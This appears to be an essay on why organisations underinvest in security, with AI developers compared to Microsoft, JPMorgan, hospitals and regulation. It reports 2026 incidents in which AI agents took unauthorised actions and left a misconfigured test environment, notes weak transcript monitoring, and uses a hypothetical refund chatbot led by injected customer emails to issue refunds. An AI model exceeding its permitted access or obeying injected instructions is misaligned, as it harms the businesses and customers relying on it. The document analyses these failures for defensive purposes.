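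The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, which consist mostly of ordinary good security practices. A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. If an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can take that copy without facing the guards and encryption around the main one.

Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures that frontier developers had "not yet comprehensively implemented", though they did not rate individual companies. The measures included giving fewer people access to the weights, running programmes to catch malicious insiders, and adding several layers of defence in case one failed. Most were feasible within about a year if companies made them a priority. RAND also judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures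 might take five years to develop. Developers therefore can't be faulted for lacking SL5, the level of security meant to stop those states, in 2024, but it is harder to excuse any that had left the urgent measures unfinished.

Experts disagreed most about measures that would slow people down. Some insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless a company limited access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If 200 researchers work with a model and new approval steps take up half an hour of each researcher's eight-hour day, the company loses the equivalent of 12 or 13 researchers. A company trying to release a model before a rival does may mind that loss more than the price of any security product.

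### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

A hacker had already broken into OpenAI by then, but the public didn't know. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. The account comes from two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

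OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't inform the FBI or other law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* adds that the executives informed the board, and quotes OpenAI as saying it had fixed the underlying problem and continued to invest in security.

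This would have been a defensible way for an ordinary software company to handle the theft of some internal discussions. But some OpenAI employees feared that if a lone hacker could get in, China could too, and that the stolen technology might eventually endanger national security. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, and Ross Anderson expected companies to spend too little on security in that situation.

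The hacker also took technical know-how, which locking up the weights wouldn't protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It is harder to contain than weights, which a company can store in a few heavily guarded places, because researchers have to discuss it with one another.

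In 2024 people could also reasonably doubt that the models were dangerous enough to need extraordinary protection. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society, and called the longer-term danger "really speculative". Nevo was more worried about later models, and told VentureBeat that they could plausibly become significant for national security within two years.

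### The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems under control. In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo the previous year calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign governments that wanted its model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and a few senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to members of the board.

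By his account, the board then pressed management about security, and management was very unhappy with him. He received an official warning, and a human resources employee told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he said it told employees that he had leaked information. He described the leak as a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing a sensitive detail, and said colleagues often did the same.

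Aschenbrenner first told Patel that OpenAI had called the memo a major reason for firing him. When Patel asked for clarification, Aschenbrenner narrowed this, saying OpenAI had told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he already had a warning over the memo.

According to NDTV, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. This only partly conflicts with his account, since OpenAI could have regarded the leak as the offence while Aschenbrenner saw the earlier warning as the reason the punishment was so severe. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the warning letter or the notes from the meeting at which OpenAI dismissed him.

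These accounts may not all refer to the same incident. The New York Times linked the memo to the intrusion of early 2023. In a reply that CryptoSlate also covered, OpenAI said it had dealt with that incident before Aschenbrenner joined. A footnote to Patel's transcript corrects an earlier link and explains that the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. There may have been a second incident that OpenAI never described publicly.

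Aschenbrenner said managers repeatedly told him that security was their top priority, but didn't treat it as one when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. If he is right, OpenAI's managers had heard the warning and could have acted on it. He was a dismissed employee with strong views about competition with China, so his word alone doesn't establish that. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. He also defended hiring talented people from around the world, though he said this carried some risks that the company had to work out how to manage.

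### What Anthropic added in May 2025

Anthropic substantially strengthened its security before any publicly known theft of its weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It therefore introduced two sets of protections, one against misuse by people with access to the model and one against theft of the weights.

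Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to them, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The second control relies on the weights' size. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the theft would take about six months, giving security staff far longer to notice it.

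Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, so the controls are closest to RAND's third level. Anthropic's limits on bandwidth went beyond the measures RAND considered urgent, since RAND had listed such limits among the more advanced measures that developers should start preparing.

Anthropic's protections against misuse included filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report in August 2026. The gap isn't evidence that anyone misused the model, but it lasted 11 months even though Anthropic had built the filters and considered them important enough to announce.

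### Who was responsible for containing the agents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. These were failures to contain a company's own systems, since no outside attacker was involved.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains how the company's July cases arose. Anthropic had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do. An outside organisation ran the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet access but was misconfigured. Anthropic had relied largely on that configuration and had too few other barriers in case it failed.

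Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents, yet it calls them a failure of operational security. Both statements can be true, because the mistake was in another organisation's environment, but Anthropic chose to run a model there with its safeguards off. In 2020 some organisations assumed that their suppliers had secured the machine-learning tools they used. Here the supplier relied on its tester to contain the model, and both had people who understood AI.

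Monitoring was weak too. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If something goes wrong in three of several thousand test runs and a company checks a random 5% of the transcripts, it has only about a 14% chance of checking any of the three.

The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas noted that it occurred in April 2026 and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic has confirmed that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation, but this doesn't prove that the incidents would otherwise never have been found.

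Part of the problem was also that even the people who know these models best could not reliably predict what they would do. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed that its models could misbehave this severely.

### Moving engineers and stopping work

Anthropic's best-known management change came in early April 2026, before the disclosures, when its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. According to Anthropic's dates, the move came too early to be part of the response to the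 July cases, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it that way.

The teams cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. They also retired old infrastructure and made internal services verify one another's identity. Much of this is traditional security work, which supports the view that the basics protect AI systems too. But the effort missed third-party tests, and the earliest incident took place the month the effort began.

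Anthropic does not say how much the work cost. If each of the 150 engineers cost $400,000 a year and spent three months away from product development, their pay came to $15 million. The unfinished features may have cost the company more. The retailer's head of product would face the same kind of choice over two weeks of one engineer's time, but someone at Anthropic had the authority to make product teams stop.

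After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It then introduced software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow a common set of practices. They must normally cut off internet access, confirm before every test that it is cut off, tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor it throughout. The rules clarify who does what, though Anthropic still depends on its partners to follow them. Anthropic had resumed outside tests by 31 August, but some of the riskier training environments remained closed.

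Shortly before Anthropic described these changes, OpenAI reported on its own incident and set out plans to improve security around such models, according to ITPro. OpenAI had also published an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models, while Anthropic was still planning one. An outside review helps people check a company's account of what went wrong, but they can't tell from a security plan how much other work the company will delay to carry it out.

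### Whether the companies acted too late

Anthropic's defence is that its exposure grew faster than its protections. By spring 2026 its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale its older monitoring couldn't handle. Anthropic was also building new infrastructure quickly. A security plan from a year earlier could have been sensible and still have covered too little. The company can add that it acted in April, before it knew of any incident, and delayed products to do the work.

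Anthropic chose how fast to build, which weakens this defence. It admits that by spring it was producing new training environments faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. The company then made a serious effort to fix the backlog. In April it stopped changing these environments for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

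Outsiders had also predicted much of this. Nevo's two-year forecast was close, and RAND had recommended several layers of defence in 2024, although to prevent theft of weights rather than to contain test agents. RAND also told developers to reduce the number of people with access to weights. Anthropic was still doing this in April 2026, nearly two years later. This suggests the work was unfinished, but it doesn't prove that the company ignored the advice, because it may have made earlier cuts.

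Critics can fairly say that most of the changes to testing followed incidents, as security spending often does elsewhere. This criticism is weaker for the May 2025 protections and the April 2026 reassignment than for outside tests. Anthropic knew that it was supplying models for those tests without their normal safeguards, and it could have required real-time monitoring beforehand, though somebody still had to decide that Anthropic was responsible for containing the model on another organisation's computers.

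The underfunding view needs some adjustment to fit these companies. Their leaders could pay for security, but they also had to let it delay research and products, and a larger budget alone wouldn't have made them accept those delays. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers security among other areas, acknowledges the organisational problem by saying that many of its goals require departments to coordinate. Skills mattered too, especially for defending against states and predicting how new models would behave.

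It is too early to tell whether the changes will last. Anthropic's reassignment was meant to be temporary, and the company doesn't say how many of the 150 engineers stayed in security work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, named after RAND's fifth and highest level of protection, appeared in 2026 and is still only a first revision. To meet a standard like that, developers will have to keep some engineers on security for years, even when nothing has gone wrong and a new model is ready to launch.

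## What has made organisations spend more on security before

In February 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows so that its engineers could learn about security and search their own code for flaws. The pause was much larger than Anthropic's in April 2026, and enough time has passed to see how much of such a change lasts. Other organisations have spent more after a breach, or because a regulator could fine them. Determined leaders, a bad breach or the threat of a fine might also get companies to secure their AI systems. But Microsoft owned Windows and could repair it, whereas a company that uses AI often can't repair the model.

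### Microsoft's ten-week stop

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed every employee on 15 January 2002 to say that if they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The website The Register reprinted the memo with some mockery. Gates had praised a change to the email program Outlook that helped keep out viruses, and The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made the change only after years of public humiliation.

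Gates's share of the credit is debatable, because attackers had already forced him to deal with security. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that the memo followed a series of famous attacks, including Code Red and Nimda, two worms that spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. Reuters' *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002) reported at the time that a company spokesman denied the memo was a response to any particular attack. These accounts can both be true if the series as a whole prompted the memo. Gates also had a commercial motive, because he wanted customers to trust .NET, Microsoft's new software platform. He told staff that earning that trust mattered more than any other part of their work.

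Still, it seems to have mattered that the memo came from Bill Gates. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry, an analyst who followed the company, gave it a better chance than the other two because it came from the top executive.

Gates described what Microsoft did next in an email to customers a year later, which CRN's *Gates Memo* reproduces. Microsoft took 8,500 Windows engineers off development work for ten weeks. It trained them in a 950-seat room that it filled twice a day for five days, according to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*. The engineers learned threat modelling, in which the people designing a program work out who might attack it and how. This exercise uncovered half of all the bugs they found that spring. Microsoft also began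 switching off some Windows services by default, so that a flaw in one of them would expose only the customers who had turned it on.

Microsoft spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002. The effort interrupted the work of 8,500 people for ten weeks, or about 1,600 years of work in total. If an engineer cost the company $100,000 a year, that time would have cost roughly $160 million, so most of the spending may have been on staff time rather than purchases.

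Microsoft then made this one-off effort routine. Its Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner described in 2004, added security work to every phase of building a product. Designers had to produce threat models, programmers had to run tools that scan code for common mistakes, and testers had to try to break the result. Before release, a team independent of the developers did a final security review. The retailer requires no such review, since its head of product can launch the refund chatbot without asking the CISO.

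In a later talk, *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner (2019) attributed much of the success to the security team's decision to help developers write secure code instead of measuring their compliance. He also credited the developers for accepting that the work was important. Lipner had worked on the process himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but his explanation fits Mink and colleagues' finding that model builders mostly had nobody to teach them.

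Microsoft's own figures suggest that the products improved. Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* compared the first year of Windows Vista, which Microsoft built under the new process, with that of Windows XP, released in 2001. People found 66 flaws in Vista, about 46% fewer than the 122 they found in XP. Microsoft issued updates on nine days for Vista and 26 for XP, though part of that drop came from its move to a monthly schedule.

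Customers objected that comparing Vista with the original XP was unfair, because Microsoft had since improved XP with a large security update called Service Pack 2. Microsoft then compared Vista with the updated XP. Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count* reports that in 2007 Microsoft fixed 28% fewer critical or important bugs in Vista than in the updated XP. The smaller gap isn't evidence against the new process, because the update also came from the security effort. A count of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Infections are closer to what customers care about, and Wilson reports that, by Microsoft's own count, Vista computers had 60% fewer malware infections than updated XP ones in the first half of 2007.

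The retailer's chief executive could do only some of this for the refund chatbot. She could stop work on it for ten weeks, but her engineers wouldn't be able to rewrite the model so that it reliably distinguished instructions from complaints. They could do the threat modelling, which needs only a list of what the chatbot reads and what it can do. They would soon consider a customer's email that orders a refund, which would lead them to the refund cap. She could also copy the final review by requiring someone outside the product team to approve every agent before it goes live. To get a better model, she would have to rely on the leaders of the company that trains it to make the same choice as Gates.

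### How Microsoft's attention lapsed

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a stolen signing key to get into Microsoft's email service. Companies use such keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who steals a key can forge tokens. Companies therefore replace their keys regularly. Microsoft had been replacing some of its keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the work was followed by a large outage, and it never finished an automatic system. The stolen key dated from 2016 and was still valid in 2023. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it on business and government accounts too.

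The intruders read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". The Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company gave security investment too low a priority. It quoted Gates's memo and found that Microsoft had "drifted away" from it. Other large cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack, so the limits of the technology at the time probably don't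 explain Microsoft's failure.

Microsoft still calls the Security Development Lifecycle fundamental to how it develops products. But the process mainly governs how engineers build software, and the decision to stop replacing keys was about running a service. The same thing could happen at the retailer. An analyst might approve the chatbot in March after reviewing it with a £40 cap on refunds. In December, a manager with a long queue of complaints might raise the cap to £400 without a new review.

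Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board knew of the initiative but still advised the company to consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved, so that feature work wouldn't compete with security work for resources. By April 2025, Microsoft had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, roughly 19 times as much as the 2002 stop took.

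Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is the largest security effort in history, because the company didn't halt development of its main products as it did in 2002. The objection is reasonable, since anyone could see that Windows development had stopped, but outsiders can't check how a company adds up parts of many people's time. Thurrott still thinks Microsoft seems sincere about improving.

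Microsoft's fourth progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. Two thirds of those 18 were therefore still some way off after 32 months, and these are Microsoft's own ratings of its work. In a change that could help companies that use AI, Microsoft now lets them give each AI agent its own managed identity, with limits on what it can log in to. The retailer would still have to choose the limits, but when a supplier builds in the controls, customers don't each have to invent their own.

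### Spending after a breach

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is one of the few companies with published figures for security spending from before and after a serious breach. In the summer of 2014, hackers stole the contact details of more than 80 million of its customers.

| Year | Annual security spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $200 million | 600 |
| 2014, planned before the breach | Over $250 million | 1,000 |
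| 2015 and 2016, planned after it | About $500 million | – |
| A later letter to shareholders | About $600 million | About 3,000 |

The first row comes from Softpedia. The plan for 2014 is also in ALTA's *Chase Plans Enhanced Cybersecurity Efforts* (2014), published that April, months before the theft. In October, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would probably double its cybersecurity budget within five years (Fortune, 2014). The bank moved faster than that. It expected to spend nearly twice the 2014 figure in each of the next two years, according to a regulatory filing cited in Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase to double cybersecurity spending*. The last row comes from SecurityWeek's *With $600 Million Cybersecurity Budget, JPMorgan Chief Endorses AI and Cloud*.

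The thieves succeeded even though the bank was already spending $250 million a year on security, up about 25% in two years. At that rate, spending would have reached some $310 million by 2016, so the breach may account for close to $190 million of the $500 million. The increase also lasted.

JPMorgan is one very rich company, but *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. It matches each to an organisation of similar size in the same industry that had reported no attack, then compares the security products both groups had in 2018 and 2022. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes trends common to both.

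| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions covered, out of five | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.46 |
| Core types of product, out of four | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Total security products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.43 |

The five functions run from identifying what needs protection to recovering after an attack. The four core types include firewalls and tools for managing logins. Attacked organisations clearly filled more of the gaps in their defences than organisations that hadn't reported an attack, and the difference was still there two or three years later. Their total number of products also rose more, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the growth in products also happened at organisations that hadn't reported an attack, so looking only at the victims would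 overstate the attacks' effect.

The database records products, though it may miss some. It does not record money or staff, and it cannot show whether anyone used the products well. Hajizada and colleagues also found that victims moved towards large suppliers with a wide range of products.

After a breach, companies spend money on repairing their reputation as well as on security. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) found from job adverts that breached companies tried to hire more security staff, but also more lawyers and public relations people.

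Spending on security before a breach seems to be better value than spending after one. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that hospitals which invested before a failure had lower failure rates and got more for their money than those which invested in response to one. The study covered 2,386 American hospitals over five years (Johnson, 2013, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). Hospitals that plan ahead may also be better run in other ways, so early spending may not explain the whole difference. But starting early should still help, because new controls take time to put in place.

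A breach can only change a company's spending on AI security if somebody recognises it as an attack on AI, and false refunds are easy to write off as ordinary fraud. The loss may also be too small to alarm anybody. Hajizada and colleagues cite research in which companies raised their security spending more when a breach was costly or when an outsider discovered it, and a run of £40 refunds would be neither costly nor discovered by an outsider.

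Even a retailer that understood what had happened might buy the wrong product. None of the 12 product categories in the ransomware study was for protecting AI, which isn't surprising because the data ended in 2022. A CISO who turns to her existing suppliers after a chatbot fraud will be limited to what they sell, and may end up buying another email scanner. To spend the money well, she needs to know that the attacker used plain language and the chatbot's own permissions. Her company can change those permissions immediately, regardless of who trained the model.

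A breach at one company can lead others to spend more on security. In 2015, the data theft at the health insurer Anthem helped CISOs get money from boards whose own companies had lost nothing. A widely reported theft through a retailer's chatbot might do as much for AI security, if the retailer explained how it happened. If the retailer disclosed only "a cyber incident", that would give other boards no reason to check their own chatbots.

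### Fines that raised spending and rules that produced paperwork

The best evidence that law can raise security spending comes from Britain. In *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023) studied two changes that strengthened the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. From 2015, the regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before issuing certain fines. In 2018, the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

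Researchers used records of more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to identify the industries it dealt with most, then compared job adverts in those industries with adverts in others in the same local area. The share of adverts asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% in those industries relative to the rest after the first change, and the rise reached 52% after the second. For example, if 20 in every 1,000 adverts had asked for such skills, a 52% rise would bring that to about 30.

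This fits Ross Anderson's argument about incentives, since fines make companies bear some of the cost of losing customers' data. The effect of the 2015 change is less certain than that of the larger fines, because the European law behind the 2018 increase passed in 2016, and some companies were presumably hiring to prepare for it.

The response varied between companies. Koutroumpis and colleagues found no significant change at companies that made little use of data, and a stronger response at those with plenty of cash. In exposed industries, the rate at which new companies started also fell by up to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of about 12%, and the rate at which companies closed rose by up to 0.9 points, from about 7%. A government that wanted the same effect for AI would have to accept that some small firms might close or never start.

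Studies of American hospitals suggest that hiring security staff and buying security products don't necessarily reduce attacks. The law there requires a minimum level of security spending. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguished hospitals that adopted security measures in substance from those that adopted them symbolically, and argued that this affects how much they benefit. For instance, a hospital might buy a monitoring system to satisfy an inspector but have nobody to read its warnings. Security Magazine summarised the result in a 2018 headline, *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks*.

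Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that early security investment did less good when hospitals made it under outside pressure than when they chose it themselves. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), they found no link between malicious breaches by insiders and whether hospitals had formally attested to meeting government requirements for electronic records.

Rules can still help the worst performers. *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, published by Kroll, which sells security services, reports Johnson and Kwon's finding that compliance improved protection at the weakest hospitals. Hospitals that kept a security plan and regularly updated it got far more from their spending. I think the most useful way to judge a rule on AI security is by whether it requires a document or a change to the system. Either kind of rule will probably bring some improvement at companies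 that do nothing, but how much depends on which of the two it requires.

### What AI law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get credit, to have appropriate cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. Most of the 28 organisations Microsoft interviewed in 2020 had no tools to deal with these attacks. But the EU has postponed the requirements, so CISOs can no longer use a 2026 deadline to argue for funding. The requirements will now apply from December 2027 to the uses that the law lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI that forms part of products with their own safety rules.

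The Act also requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to protect those models and the hardware that holds them. Regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. It applies to the companies that can meet it, because only the developer can guard its own copy of the weights.

The refund chatbot probably falls outside both sets of rules. It doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk. The developer of its model may have to keep spies from stealing the weights, but that won't stop a customer from talking the chatbot into a refund.

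Illinois has an AI audit law, and the hospitals' experience suggests that the effect of any such audit depends on what the auditors check. Companies will write AI policies if auditors only ask whether they have one, but they will have to fix their agents' permissions before the audit if auditors send the agents a few dozen emails with hidden instructions and record what they do.

Lawmakers also have to decide how to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the company that uses it. Suppose 1,000 retailers rent the same model and each loses £10,000 a year to injected refund requests, or £10 million in all. The developer could spend £300,000 a year on training that would prevent a tenth of these losses. The training would save the retailers £1 million a year in total, but no single retailer would pay £300,000 to save £1,000, and the developer would save nothing.

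If the law made the developer pay 40% of the losses, the training would save it £400,000 and be worth doing. Each retailer would still lose £5,400 a year and have good reason to spend £4,000 on a refund cap. If the developer had to pay for everything, the retailers would have no financial reason to build the caps, and the developer can't build them for the retailers. The developer would likewise have no financial reason to do the training if the retailers bore all the losses. The right split depends on how much each side can prevent, which nobody has measured well.

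### Insurance

Insurers can act a little like regulators by refusing to cover companies that lack certain controls, or by charging them more. Insurers also stand to lose money if the controls don't work. For this to help with AI, they would need to know which controls reduce losses, but they have few past claims to learn from.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which could make companies more careful. Suppose a retailer expects to lose £10,000 a year to chatbot fraud, and a cap on refunds would cost £4,000 and prevent all of it. If a policy covered 80% of the losses, the retailer would bear only £2,000 a year, and the cap would take two years to pay for itself. If the policy excluded AI, the retailer would bear the full £10,000, and the cap would pay for itself in about five months.

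That works only if somebody at the retailer reads the exclusion and tells the people who run the chatbot. The person who renews the insurance may work in finance and not know that the company has an AI agent. Exclusions also do nothing about losses that fall on customers, and could leave a small company unable to compensate them. An insurer that doesn't cover AI losses has no reason to inspect a client's agents or to keep records of what goes wrong with them.
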